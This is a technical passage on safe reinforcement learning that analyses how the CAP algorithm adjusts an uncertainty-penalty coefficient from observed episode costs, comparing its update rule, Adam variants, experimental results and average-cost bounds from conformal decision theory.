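Like the rule of Lekeufack and colleagues, the method also assumes the worst possible outcome for the next case, and it gives that case the largest weight any case could have. With b = 1, this raises the estimate to 4.3% for 1,000 past cases and 5.6% for 200. The same policy is therefore acceptable only with the larger dataset.

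The risk may go up and down as b changes, so Prinster and colleagues search from the safe end and stop before the first value whose estimated risk is too high. The standard method searches from the aggressive end and could accept a setting that looks safe only by chance. Their theorem bounds the expected loss by the target plus a term that grows with how much the chosen b depends on any single past case.

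In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences of the kind used to design biological molecules. The method let the researchers control the share of infeasible proposals, which soon rose above 80% without it. Moderate limits also led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

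The same search would not work as well for κ, because the largest κ is not necessarily safe. In the riverside path example, a search that moves down from κ = 50 finds a true cost of 40 at its first value and stops, so it never reaches the safe values between 0.8 and 4. An agent would need a known safe policy at the cautious end, as SOOPER has.

Reweighting is also hard to apply to planners. A planner that always carries out its best plan gives every other action a probability of zero, so its past episodes contain no information about plans it never chose. Randomising the actions solves this, but the weights can then become very large, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each of 100 recorded actions, the episode gets a weight of about 13,800, and a few such episodes can largely determine the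 estimate.

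## Adjusting the coefficient from observed cost: the CAP algorithm

An agent in training already runs real episodes, and each one provides a measurement of the true cost of acting under the current κ. CAP, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses one value of κ per episode and then adjusts it based on the observed cost. The designer therefore doesn't need to know in advance what cost every other value would have produced.

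### The loop

The agent first collects data with random actions, for 1,000 steps on HalfCheetah and 5,000 in the car-racing task. It then repeats five steps:

1. Fit the model to all the data so far.
2. Find the plan or policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose total of c + κu in the model is within C.
3. Carry it out for one real episode and store the data.
4. Add up the episode's real costs to get J.
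5. Replace κ by max(0, κ + α(J − C)), where α is a step size.

The maximum in step 5 keeps κ from becoming negative, which would turn the penalty into a bonus for uncertain plans.

Suppose C = 10, α = 0.05 and κ starts at 1. A robot prefers a fast route with a predicted cost of 7 and a total uncertainty of 2. Its penalised cost is 7 + 2κ, which stays within C as long as κ is at most 1.5. If κ is larger, the robot takes a slow route. The real costs below are invented, and for simplicity the model stays the same throughout.

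| Episode | κ | Penalised cost of fast route | Route taken | Real cost J | Change in κ | New κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.0 | fast | 18 | +0.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 9.8 | fast | 14 | +0.20 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 10.2 | slow | 9 | −0.05 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 10.1 | slow | 4 | −0.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 9.5 | fast | 12 | +0.10 | 1.35 |

Two high-cost episodes raise κ enough to rule out the fast route, and two low-cost episodes then lower it enough for the robot to take that route again. In a real run, the agent would also refit the model after each episode, which would move the predicted cost of the fast route towards its true cost and change the required κ.

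J comes from a single episode, so it depends partly on chance. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 5, chance typically shifts each update in this example by about 0.25, which is as large as most of the changes in the table.

On HalfCheetah, J is also a discounted total with γ = 0.99. The first 100 of an episode's 1,000 steps carry 63% of the weight and the last 500 less than 1%, so κ hardly responds to speeding late in an episode. Ma and colleagues drop the discount for binary costs, where J is the number of steps that incur a cost.

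### Planning in finite problems

If the problem is finite, the agent can solve step 2 exactly. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. Reward and cost are both linear in these shares, so finding the best policy is a linear program, which standard software can solve:

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ρ(s, a)(c(s, a) + κu(s, a)) ≤ (1 − γ)C

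and, for every state s, Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ₀(s) + γ Σ T̂(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

Here μ₀(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s. The last line requires the time spent in a state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals from all states. The gridworld problem of Ma and colleagues has 256 unknown shares, 64 balance equations of this kind, and one cost constraint.

To turn the solution into a policy, the agent takes each action in proportion to its share in that state. Ma and colleagues also offer the shortcut of always taking the action with the largest share, which they call equivalent when the optimal policy is unique. The shortcut fails when the optimal policy has to randomise. For example, a problem might have one state, a fast action with reward and cost of 1, a slow action with reward and cost of 0, and an average cost limit of 0.6. The only optimal policy takes the fast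 action 60% of the time. The shortcut would take it every time, at an average cost of 1, which is above the limit.

If κ is too large, the linear program has no solution, so the first episode begins with the halving search described earlier. Suppose the most cautious policy has a predicted cost of 0.02 per step and an average u of 0.3, and the limit is 0.1 per step. It meets the limit only if κ is at most about 0.27, so the search starts at 10 and halves κ six times, stopping at 0.156. Unless 10 already works, the accepted value is more than half the largest feasible one.

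The search finds the most cautious setting that the problem allows, which may be more or less cautious than safety requires. Ma and colleagues describe the search only for the first episode. If a later violation raised κ so high that the program had no solution, an implementer would have to repeat the halving or keep the previous policy.

### Planning with sampled action sequences

For continuous problems, CAP uses the constrained cross-entropy method. The planner samples action sequences from a normal distribution, simulates each in the model and computes its reward and penalised cost. It selects a small group of sequences, called elites, fits a new normal distribution to them and samples again. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the mean of the last distribution. On HalfCheetah, it uses five rounds of 500 sequences, each 30 actions long, and selects 50 elites per round. In car racing,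 it uses ten rounds of 1,000 sequences, each 12 actions long, and selects 100 elites per round.

The planner selects elites by reward or by penalised cost, depending on how many sequences are feasible in the model. If 60 of the 500 HalfCheetah sequences are feasible, it keeps the 50 of them with the highest reward. If only 49 are feasible, it ignores reward and keeps the 50 sequences with the lowest penalised cost, which are the 49 feasible ones and one infeasible one. The planner of Liu and colleagues is closely related, but ignores reward only when no sequence is feasible.

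Unlike the linear program, this planner always returns a plan, so it needs no initial search, and Ma and colleagues set the first κ by hand. However, the returned plan may be infeasible even in the model. If κ is so large that there are never enough feasible sequences, the planner minimises c + κu and reward has no influence. The algorithm also does not check whether the final mean, which is a new sequence, is feasible. Passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right may both be feasible, but their average can lead into it. Repeated rounds usually reduce this risk by concentrating the samples around one option.

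The pseudocode compares the cost of a 30-step plan with C, which covers a whole episode, and omits the rescaling that an implementer needs. The HalfCheetah limit of 152 corresponds to a steady speed of about 1.52, and 30 discounted steps at that speed cost only about 40. Even at twice the permitted speed, the cost before the penalty would be 79, well within the limit. OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a version of CAP that multiplies each plan's penalised cost by 1,000 divided by the number of planned steps. This also scales up the penalty. With κ = 1 and u = 0.1 at every step, the penalty on a 30-step plan rises from 3 to 100. The 1,000 is fixed in the code, so in an environment with 500-step episodes the planner would overestimate every total by a factor of two.

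### The missing proportional term

Ma and colleagues call their rule proportional-integral control, but their equation contains only the integral part. Without clipping, κ is its starting value plus α times the sum of all past errors J − C. In the worked example, the errors 8, 4, −1, −6 and 2 add up to 7, so the final κ is 1 + 0.05 × 7 = 1.35. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) identify the same update, applied to the Lagrange multiplier λ, as integral control.

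A proportional-integral controller would set κ to a constant plus α times the sum of the errors plus k times the latest error. Subtracting the previous episode's value from the current one gives the rule in the form of an update:

κₜ₊₁ = κₜ + α(Jₜ − C) + k(Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁)

CAP lacks the last term. In *Reference Implementation of the PID Controller*, Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues compute the same kind of increment from the change in the proportional part. Hägglund also co-wrote the work on PID control that Ma and colleagues cite for their controller.

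The extra term responds to whether the cost is rising or falling. In the second episode of the example, the cost is still 4 above the limit but has fallen by 4. With k = 0.05, the integral part would add 0.2 and the proportional part would subtract 0.2, leaving κ at 1.4. In the fifth episode, the cost jumps from 4 to 12, so the integral part would add 0.1 and the proportional part another 0.4. Stooke and colleagues introduced this term for λ because the integral rule alone tends to overshoot and oscillate.

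CAP clips the stored κ itself. Sundström and colleagues recommend this because it prevents windup, the accumulation of old errors that a controller must undo before it can respond. If a designer instead stored the full sum and clipped only the value passed to the planner, ten episodes with a cost of 4 would lower the stored value from 0.1 to −2.9, and it would take eight episodes with a cost of 18 before the penalty became positive again. In CAP, the same ten episodes lower κ only to 0, and the first episode with a cost of 18 raises it to 0.4.

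### Adam changes the steps

The equation also differs from the algorithm that Ma and colleagues ran. Their table of settings lists Adam as the optimiser for κ, with a learning rate of 0.1 on HalfCheetah and 0.01 in car racing. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed this method for training with noisy gradients. With e = J − C and their default settings, it keeps two running averages:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1e

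v ← 0.999v + 0.001e²

Both m and v start at zero, so after t episodes Adam corrects them by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ. It then changes κ by α times the corrected m divided by the square root of the corrected v.

In the first episode the two corrected averages are e and e², so the coefficient moves up or down by exactly α. The step is the same whether the cost exceeds the limit by 1 or by 100. Later steps depend on recent errors. The table compares the two rules on the example's five costs.

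| Episode | J − C | Step from the equation, α = 0.05 | Step from Adam, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +0.40 | +0.100 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.20 | +0.093 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.05 | +0.065 |
| 4 | −6 | −0.30 | +0.012 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.10 | +0.020 |

Adam raises κ after the third and fourth episodes even though both were within the limit, because its average of past errors is still positive.

This delay can be dangerous in the other direction. Suppose a HalfCheetah agent that has not yet learned to run has a cost of 53 in each of its first ten episodes, about what Ma and colleagues measured for a random policy. Each error is then −99, and Adam lowers κ by 0.1 every time, from 1 to 0. The agent then learns to run and has a cost of 160 in every episode, 8 above the limit. Adam's running average of the errors stays negative for another 20 episodes, so κ stays at 0 until after the 21st violation in a row.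 Clipping κ does not help, because the average still includes the old errors. Ma and colleagues report an average of fewer than two violations per HalfCheetah run, so nothing this extreme happened in their experiments. A designer can avoid the problem by replacing the factors 0.9 and 0.1 with 0 and 1, which gives every step the sign of the latest error.

Adam has the practical advantage that its learning rate does not depend on the units of cost. Kingma and Ba show that multiplying all the errors by a constant leaves its steps unchanged. In the plain equation, the steps are proportional to the error. With α = 0.1 and a first error of −99, it would lower κ by 9.9 and remove the whole penalty after one episode, whereas Adam would lower κ from 1 to 0.9. Combining the printed equation with the learning rate from the table therefore gives a very different algorithm.

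The running average does not supply the missing proportional term, because it delays the response to a change in cost, while a proportional term speeds it up. The name "proportional-integral control" could still fit if the controller's output were defined as the change in a parameter. According to Stooke and colleagues, An and colleagues (2018) described gradient descent this way, as proportional control, and momentum, a running average of gradients, as proportional-integral control. But Ma and colleagues describe κ itself as the control input, which makes the plain update integral control.

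OmniSafe's code shows how similar the updates of κ and λ are. It stores CAP's coefficient in its general class for Lagrange multipliers, labels it a Lagrange multiplier in the training log, and describes it in a comment as a trade-off between cost and reward. But the planner multiplies the uncertainty term by this coefficient, so it is κ, and this version of CAP has no λ.

The class defines a loss of −κ(J − C), where J is the mean episode cost in the log, and takes one optimisation step to reduce it. Plain gradient descent on this loss gives exactly CAP's printed equation. OmniSafe's documentation shows only that equation, but the configuration file can name any PyTorch optimiser, including Adam. After the step, the class clips κ at zero and, optionally, at an upper bound. SafePO, a similar library, always uses Adam for λ, and its *Lagrangian Methods* gives smoother updates as the reason.

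### Learning from violations

The main argument for feedback is that no single κ suits every task and stage of training, and the agent observes the real cost anyway. The update takes almost no computation and requires no bound on the model's error. It also corrects for everything that affects the final cost, including the units of u and the planner's tendency to select plans whose cost the model underestimates. CAP always uses an episode from the latest policy, whereas calibration relies on old episodes.

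The controller in *SIT-LMPC* (2026) adjusts its penalties without waiting for a real violation. It penalises distance from permitted states instead of model uncertainty, and selects penalty weights that produce feasible trajectories among those it samples. This can prevent needless caution. But if the predictions behind the trajectories are too optimistic, unsafe weights will also seem to produce feasible trajectories, and only real costs can correct this error.

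Under the printed equation, CAP raises κ only after an episode has exceeded the cost limit, so it learns from the violations it is supposed to prevent. Ignoring clipping, the sum of all the errors J − C equals the total change in κ divided by α. If κ starts at 1 and has to reach 3, then with α = 0.05 the real costs must exceed the limit by a total of 40, plus the total amount by which other episodes fall below it. A larger α reduces this total but can make the adjustment unstable.

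The agent learns very little from some violations, because their causes cannot be identified from J. At the icy crossing described earlier, the agent rejects the plan only when κ is above 500. Each accident there exceeds the limit by 5, so with α = 0.05 it would raise κ by 0.25. If refitting the model did not help, raising κ from 5 to 500 would take 1,980 accidents.

Safe episodes also carry information. An episode with a cost of 4 against a limit of 10 indicates that the current κ may be stricter than necessary. A designer can start with a large κ and let it fall, so that the agent learns mostly from episodes that stay below the limit. With α = 0.05, lowering κ from 5 to 3 requires the gaps between cost and limit to add up to 40. As and colleagues did something similar by hand when they tested their car and walking robot with the largest coefficient first.

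This works only if the initial κ is large enough and the planner can still find a useful plan. Even then, a safe episode is evidence about the plan the agent carried out, whereas a lower κ allows plans it has not tried or has already found to have a high cost. In the worked example, the two safe episodes on the slow route gave no evidence about the fast one, yet they lowered κ enough for the robot to take the fast route again. The printed rule also cannot keep a margin that turns out to be safe, since it lowers κ after every episode below the limit.

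The reply fails completely in the car-racing task, where the limit is 0 and costs are never negative, so J − C is never below zero. Under the printed equation, an episode with zero cost leaves κ unchanged and every skid raises it. With Adam, κ can continue to rise after a zero-cost episode because of earlier skids. κ therefore never comes down if its initial value is too large, and if the value is too small, the car has to skid to correct it.

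## Fixed and adjusted coefficients compared in experiments

In 2021, Ma and colleagues tested CAP's adjusted κ against several fixed values on random gridworlds, HalfCheetah and car racing. They kept the planner, model and uncertainty term the same and changed only how the agent set κ. These experiments are still the main direct evidence on whether adjusting κ helps.

### One hundred random gridworlds

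Each of the 100 gridworlds had randomly drawn rewards and costs. Training lasted 30 rounds of 500 steps, with a cost limit of 0.1 per step. In this experiment, a violation is a policy that exceeds the limit, so a run could have at most about 30. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the gridworlds.

| κ | Return | Cost per step | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 0.494 ± 0.061 | 0.098 ± 0.006 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
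| 0.1 | 0.454 ± 0.074 | 0.089 ± 0.0055 | 0.7 ± 2.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 ± 0.071 | 0.091 ± 0.0093 | 2.22 ± 5.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 ± 0.069 | 0.0938 ± 0.0104 | 6.0 ± 8.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 ± 0.064 | 0.0965 ± 0.0079 | 10.23 ± 10.08 |

Without a penalty (κ = 0), about a third of the policies exceeded the limit. The adjusted κ had no violations and a higher return than any positive fixed value. Its return was about four standard errors above that of a fixed κ of 0.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The adjusted κ and κ = 0 had returns too close to tell apart.

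Ma and colleagues attribute the weakness of fixed values to differences between gridworlds, since the same κ is too small for some and too large for others. The results for κ = 0.1 support this. A mean of 0.7 violations with a standard deviation of 2.48 is possible only if more than half of the gridworlds had no violations and at least one had ten or more. Ma and colleagues did not try a somewhat larger fixed value. It might have prevented violations in every gridworld, since they fell steadily as κ rose, but it would probably have lowered the return further.

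With κ = 0.01, the return was 6% lower than with no penalty, and raising κ to 0.05 did not lower it further. This is hard to explain because after 59 visits, the average for this experiment, κ = 0.01 adds only 0.0013 to the cost of a step, or about 1% of the limit. The penalty may have kept the agent from exploring early in training, but Ma and colleagues do not discuss the drop.

The count of zero violations seems to leave out the first CAP policy. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues report that this policy had a higher average return than the best feasible policy, and explain that it may have broken the constraint. It must have done so in at least some gridworlds, because no feasible policy can earn more than the best feasible one, and noise in the measured returns would largely average out over 100 gridworlds. The omission matters for the comparison with κ = 0.1, whose average of 0.7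 violations is less than one per gridworld. If the count included the first policy for the fixed values but not for the adjusted one, the difference in safety between κ = 0.1 and the adjusted κ could disappear.

The count also seems to use each policy's true expected cost, which researchers can calculate in a gridworld, rather than the measured cost. Ma and colleagues report that κ oscillated as it fell, and their rule raises κ only after a measured cost above the limit, so some measurements must have exceeded it. This is expected even for feasible policies. If a policy's true cost is 0.098 per step and each step costs 0 or 1 independently, the average over 500 steps will exceed 0.1 about four times in ten. Zero violations therefore means that the later policies were feasible on average, although some of their rounds still went over the limit.

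### HalfCheetah and car racing

Ma and colleagues compared the adjusted κ with fixed values of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the two control tasks. Training lasted 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and 200 in car racing. They averaged return and cost over the last ten episodes, and counted violations as the number of episodes in all of training whose cost exceeded the limit.

| κ | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Violations in 100 episodes | Car-racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Violations in 200 episodes |
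|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 1,456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 1,092.9 | 111.5 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| 0 | 1,588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |

On HalfCheetah, the reward is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and the cost is its speed in either direction. Running forward faster therefore raises both, and the best feasible policy runs just below the speed limit. The robot reached 95% of the limit with the adjusted κ and 73% with κ fixed at 1, and this gap in speed accounts for nearly all of the difference in return. The two smallest values of κ gave higher returns only because the robot broke the limit. With κ = 10 the robot hardly moved, and its return was slightly below the −29.3 of a random policy.

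Runs with the adjusted κ had more violations than runs with κ fixed at 1, but the difference on HalfCheetah is too small to mean much. Every average is a multiple of a third, allowing for rounding, which is consistent with three runs per setting. The adjusted κ's average of 1.7 would then mean five violating episodes out of 300, compared with none for the fixed κ. Ma and colleagues' table gives no standard deviations for these tasks.

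In car racing, the difference is much larger. The adjusted κ had about three times as many violations as a fixed κ of 1 and three and a half times the return. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful a skid is. Ma and colleagues argue that every method has to skid at first when the limit is 0, so the rate at which violations accumulate is more informative than their number. They report that the adjusted κ had the lowest rate among the settings that learned to drive to any real extent, which excludes the two safest settings. The exclusion is reasonable, since a κ of 1 earned little more than the 3.9 of a random policy, but the claim depends on how much return counts as learning to drive.

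On both tasks, the adjusted κ had more violations than the fixed values 1 and 10. Ma and colleagues also describe it as having far fewer violations than the fixed values, but that is true only of 0 and 0.1.

A larger κ did not always improve safety. In car racing, there were more violations with κ = 10 (52) than with κ = 1 (30.3). This may be chance, given so few runs, but it fits the earlier point that a larger κ can steer the planner towards plans with a higher true cost. A larger κ did not always reduce the return either, as κ = 0.1 had a higher return, lower cost and fewer violations than κ = 0.

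The effect of adjustment shows most clearly when each adjusted run is compared with results for κ fixed at its starting value. On HalfCheetah, where κ started at 1, adjusting it raised the return by a third and added 1.7 violations. In car racing, where κ started at 0.1, adjusting it cut violations by 37% and the return by 39%. In both tasks, adjustment therefore changed the agent's behaviour in the direction appropriate to the constraint, making the needlessly slow robot faster and the skidding car more cautious.

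### Feedback or a change of coefficient

The fixed values in the control tasks were a factor of ten apart, so a good constant could lie between them. On HalfCheetah, the final cost fell from 179.9 at κ = 0.1 to 111.5 at κ = 1. If the cost changes smoothly in between, a fixed κ between 0.3 and 0.6 would also have ended near 144. Nobody knows how many violations that value would have caused earlier in training. It might have matched the adjusted κ, or it might have done worse because a model trained on a few episodes may need a larger penalty than one trained on a hundred.

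Even if a good constant κ exists, the designer has to find it. On HalfCheetah, a designer who tried 10 and then 1 would run 200 episodes with no violations, but going on to 0.1 would add 70 violations. CAP found a suitable κ within a single run of 100 episodes. This is the best practical argument for adjusting κ, and it holds even if some constant does better than the adjusted κ.

But CAP has settings of its own, and Ma and colleagues made two of them, the starting κ and the learning rate, ten times smaller in car racing than on HalfCheetah. They do not report how they chose these values or how the results depend on them. The fixed values were the same for both tasks, so settings that suited each task may explain part of the adjusted version's success.

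The starting value probably matters a lot in car racing. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam moves κ by at most about 0.01 per episode when costs are falling, so κ needs about 90 episodes to rise from 0.1 to 1, and by then almost half of the training is over. Starting at 1 would presumably have prevented many skids, but with a cost limit of 0, κ never decreases, so the car might never have learned to drive.

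The starting value complicates the comparison even more in the gridworlds. The fixed values went up to 0.1, whereas the halving search for the first adjusted value began at 10 and stopped near the most cautious setting that the model allowed. κ tended to fall from there. A coefficient that starts high and ends low has an advantage on both measures, because violations count over the whole run but return counts only at the end, at least in the control tasks. A high κ prevents violations early on, when the model is poor, and a low κ permits a high return later.

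A preset schedule could have the same shape. For example, if the search stops at κ = 0.156, the agent could use that value in the first round and reduce it by 10% in every later round, regardless of the observed costs. After 30 rounds, κ would be 0.007. Ma and colleagues did not test such a schedule, so their gridworld results do not separate the effect of cost feedback from that of starting high and ending low.

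The initial search also fits κ to each gridworld before the agent has observed any policy's cost. A gridworld with many safe paths allows a larger starting value than one with few. Ma and colleagues cite the large differences between the κ sequences of different gridworlds as evidence that CAP finds suitable values for each, but some of this variation may come from the initial search and some from noise in the measured costs.

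A more demanding experiment would record the κ sequence of one CAP run and replay it in a second run on the same gridworld with new random data, so that κ no longer responded to the agent's own costs. If the second agent did as well as the first, a suitable schedule would be enough, although the designer would still need a way to find it. Replaying the sequence on a different gridworld would test how much the schedule has to suit the task.

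In car racing, κ could only rise, and adjusting it still reduced violations, which is some evidence that a falling schedule is not the whole explanation. A preset rising schedule might have done the same. On HalfCheetah, κ started at a value that was safe when fixed, so the gain in return came from lowering it, but a preset schedule that lowered it to the right level would have produced the same gain.

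### Comparisons with other algorithms

Ma and colleagues also compared CAP with two model-free methods: PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier λ, and FOCOPS, which uses projection to keep its policy updates close to the constraint. On HalfCheetah, 11% of PPO-Lagrangian's episodes and 20% of FOCOPS's exceeded the limit over 1,000 episodes, compared with 1.7% of CAP's over 100 episodes. Neither model-free method had any violations in its first 100 episodes, because neither had yet learned to run fast enough to exceed the limit.

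In the first 200 episodes of car racing, FOCOPS had 172 violations and a return of 16.2, both worse than CAP's. PPO-Lagrangian had 101.3 violations, only slightly more than CAP, but learned to stand still. These results favor model-based planning with a penalty, but they provide little evidence about whether adjusting κ helps. On HalfCheetah, the planner with κ fixed at 1 also learned faster than the two model-free methods and had no violations. Without a penalty, the same planner exceeded the limit in 80 of 100 episodes, so learning a model was not enough to make it safe.

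The most relevant test by another group is in OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms*, a benchmark of the library's own implementations. It compares CAP with CCEPETS, which uses the same kind of planner without the uncertainty penalty. One task is to steer a simulated car past hazards to a goal, and the other is to do the same with a simpler point-shaped robot. Both have a cost limit of 1. The results below are for a million training steps, and the accompanying script specifies five random seeds.

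| Method | Car reward | Car cost | Point reward | Point cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCEPETS, no penalty | 27.60 ± 1.21 | 1.03 ± 0.29 | 24.98 ± 0.05 | 1.87 ± 1.27 |
| CAP | 23.33 ± 6.34 | 0.48 ± 0.17 | 9.45 ± 8.62 | 0.64 ± 0.77 |
| SafeLOOP | 22.09 ± 0.30 | 0.16 ± 0.15 | 22.94 ± 0.72 | 0.04 ± 0.07 |

The penalty brought the average cost below the limit on both tasks. It reduced the reward by 15% for the car and by 62% for the point robot, where the large standard deviation suggests that some runs learned far less than others. SafeLOOP, which combines planning with off-policy learning, had lower costs than CAP on both tasks and more than twice CAP's reward with the point robot.

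The implementation may partly explain CAP's poor reward. OmniSafe scales up each plan's penalty along with its cost, so even a moderate κ can make the planner ignore reward. The adjustment should eventually compensate by lowering κ, but the final costs were still well below the limit. The benchmark has no version with a fixed positive κ and does not report violations during training, so it tests the penalty as a whole.

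Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) state in *OmniSafe* that they tested the library's algorithms to confirm that the results agree with the original papers. But Ma and colleagues did not use the benchmark's two navigation tasks, so the benchmark does not replicate their experiments and can't confirm their figures for HalfCheetah or car racing.

CAP had mixed results as a baseline in later work. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained it on two driving tasks and three drone tasks, all with a cost limit of 0. The trained controllers stayed safe for 500 steps from 99.9% of starting states in lane following, 89.5% when avoiding moving vehicles, and over 99% on both tasks with a drone that moves in two dimensions.

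With a drone in three dimensions, CAP was safe from 59.2% of starting states, PPO-Lagrangian from 81.2%, and a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts λ with a full PID controller from 88.3%. All three earned similar rewards. The paper's own method, which checks its controllers mathematically during training, was safe from every sampled state on all five tasks. The experiments included no fixed κ, so CAP's lower safety rate with the drone could come from its model, its planner or the way it sets the coefficient.

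No other group appears to have published a comparison of CAP's adjusted κ with fixed positive values, or a newer method that adjusts the coefficient of an uncertainty penalty from observed costs. Recent methods usually adapt something else. Hou and colleagues respond to the observed mean cost with a separate PID controller and keep the coefficient of their disagreement penalty fixed. *UNIQ* adapts its degree of caution, but it works from recorded data and applies the penalty to estimated reward.

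In Eisele and colleagues' method, the agent becomes less cautious as its uncertainty falls. It retrains its model on new data, which enlarges the region where uncertainty is below a fixed threshold and gives the agent more freedom. A fixed κ has a similar effect whenever u shrinks with data, as it does in the gridworlds. CAP also adjusts κ, and a fair test of that adjustment would have to show that caution declines too slowly or too quickly without it.

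Fixed coefficients are also common in methods that do not penalise uncertainty. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, PPOCost, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. That multiple serves as λ, so comparing it with an adjusted multiplier would not show how to set κ.

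## When the adjustment converges: bounds on average cost

Convergence of an adjusted κ can mean three things. κ itself may settle at one value, the average cost over all episodes may fall to the limit, or every episode after some point may meet the limit. The third matters most for safety, but researchers can prove only the second with few assumptions.

The average cost can meet the limit even if κ never converges and some episodes exceed the limit. Suppose the cost limit C is 10, the step size α is 0.05, and a robot has two routes. It takes the fast route, which costs 20, when κ is below 1.2, and otherwise takes the slow route, which costs 0. If κ starts at 1, the first episode costs 20 and raises κ to 1.5. The second episode costs 0 and lowers κ back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Each pair of episodes averages exactly 10, although every other episode costs twice the limit.

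Under the plain update, κ settles if every late episode meets the limit, because it then never rises again and can't fall below zero. If κ settles, its changes shrink to zero, so any excess over the limit does too, and the average cost meets the limit. With a constant α, random variation in cost usually prevents κ from settling, even if the expected cost is exactly C.

### Adding up the updates

As described earlier, without clipping the errors J − C add up to the total change in κ divided by α. The average excess over T episodes is therefore

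(1/T) Σ (Jₜ − C) = (κ_end − κ_start) / (αT)

Clipping κ at zero can only make it larger than the plain update would. The excess in each episode is therefore at most the change in κ divided by α, so the equation becomes an upper bound on the average cost.

This holds for any environment, model or uncertainty term, however bad, because the derivation uses only the update rule. The average cost meets the limit in the long run whenever κ grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Suppose α = 0.05. If κ grows like √T, it reaches 100 after 10,000 episodes, when the average excess is 0.2 and still falling. If κ keeps rising by 0.1 per episode, the average excess stays at 2.

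The bound holds as long as κ rises by at least α(J − C) after an episode whose cost J is above the limit C, and falls by no more than α(C − J) after an episode below it. A designer can therefore leave κ unchanged after some safe episodes. The bound no longer holds once κ reaches OmniSafe's optional maximum, because further violations can't raise κ. Repeating CAP's initial halving search later in training also breaks the bound, because it lowers κ without any low-cost episodes to justify the reduction. With α = 0.05, halving κ from 2 to 1 allows another 20 units of total excess cost.

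### A setting that is always safe

The formula doesn't bound the average cost unless something stops κ from growing. Lekeufack and colleagues provide a condition that does this in the online version of conformal decision theory. Their method uses the same update as CAP to adjust any parameter that controls how cautious decisions are. Raising their parameter makes decisions more aggressive, so the signs are reversed here to match κ.

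They call a family of decisions eventually safe if there is a value κ_safe and a number of episodes K with the following property. Whenever κ stays at or above κ_safe for K episodes in a row, the average cost of those episodes is within the limit, whatever happens in the environment. K can be greater than 1 because even a cautious agent may need time to get out of a bad situation. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and κ starts no higher than κ_safe + α, the theorem states that, for any T of at least K,

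average cost ≤ C + ( (κ_safe − κ_start)/α + K ) / T

The proof shows that κ never exceeds κ_safe + Kα. A single update raises κ by at most α, so κ would have to stay above κ_safe for K episodes before passing that bound. But the average cost over those K episodes is within the limit, so κ can't have risen overall. Substituting the bound into the formula for the average excess gives the theorem.

Suppose α = 0.05, κ starts at 0, a κ of 2 is always safe and K = 1. The total excess is then at most 2/0.05 + 1 = 41, so the average cost over 1,000 episodes is at most 0.041 above the limit. After 100 episodes the bound is 0.41, which is of little use when costs lie between 0 and 1.

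A high starting κ gives a stronger result. If K = 1 and κ starts at κ_safe + α or above, it never rises above its starting value. The total excess is therefore never positive, and the running average cost is within the limit after every episode. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit, because earlier episodes below it offset them.

The condition holds naturally in one of Lekeufack and colleagues' simulations, in which a robot picks items from a conveyor belt and fails more often as the belt speeds up. Slowing the belt always helps, and the average failure rate over 1,000 runs never exceeded the permitted 5%. The robot also picked up about as many items as one whose designer knew the right speed in advance.

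Another of their experiments adjusts something closer to a cost penalty. A simulated robot crosses a busy part of the Stanford campus among pedestrians recorded on video. Its planner weighs progress towards the goal against distance from the predicted positions of people, and the update adjusts the weight on distance. The target is an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

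| Weight on distance | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | yes |
| Adjusted, step size 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | yes |
| Adjusted, step size 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | no |
| Adjusted, step size 500 | 17.3 s | 4.0 m | 1.12 m | no |
| Adjusted, step size 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | no |
| Fixed, cautious | never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | no |

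Lekeufack and colleagues conclude that the robot is safe as long as the step size is large enough for it to react to people nearby. The table has only one run per setting, all in the same video, so the threshold between 50 and 100 may not be reliable. More importantly, every robot in the table met the target for average distance, including the one that ignored pedestrians, so the quantity that the theorem bounds did not distinguish the robots that hit someone from those that did not.

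### Where a cost penalty may not qualify

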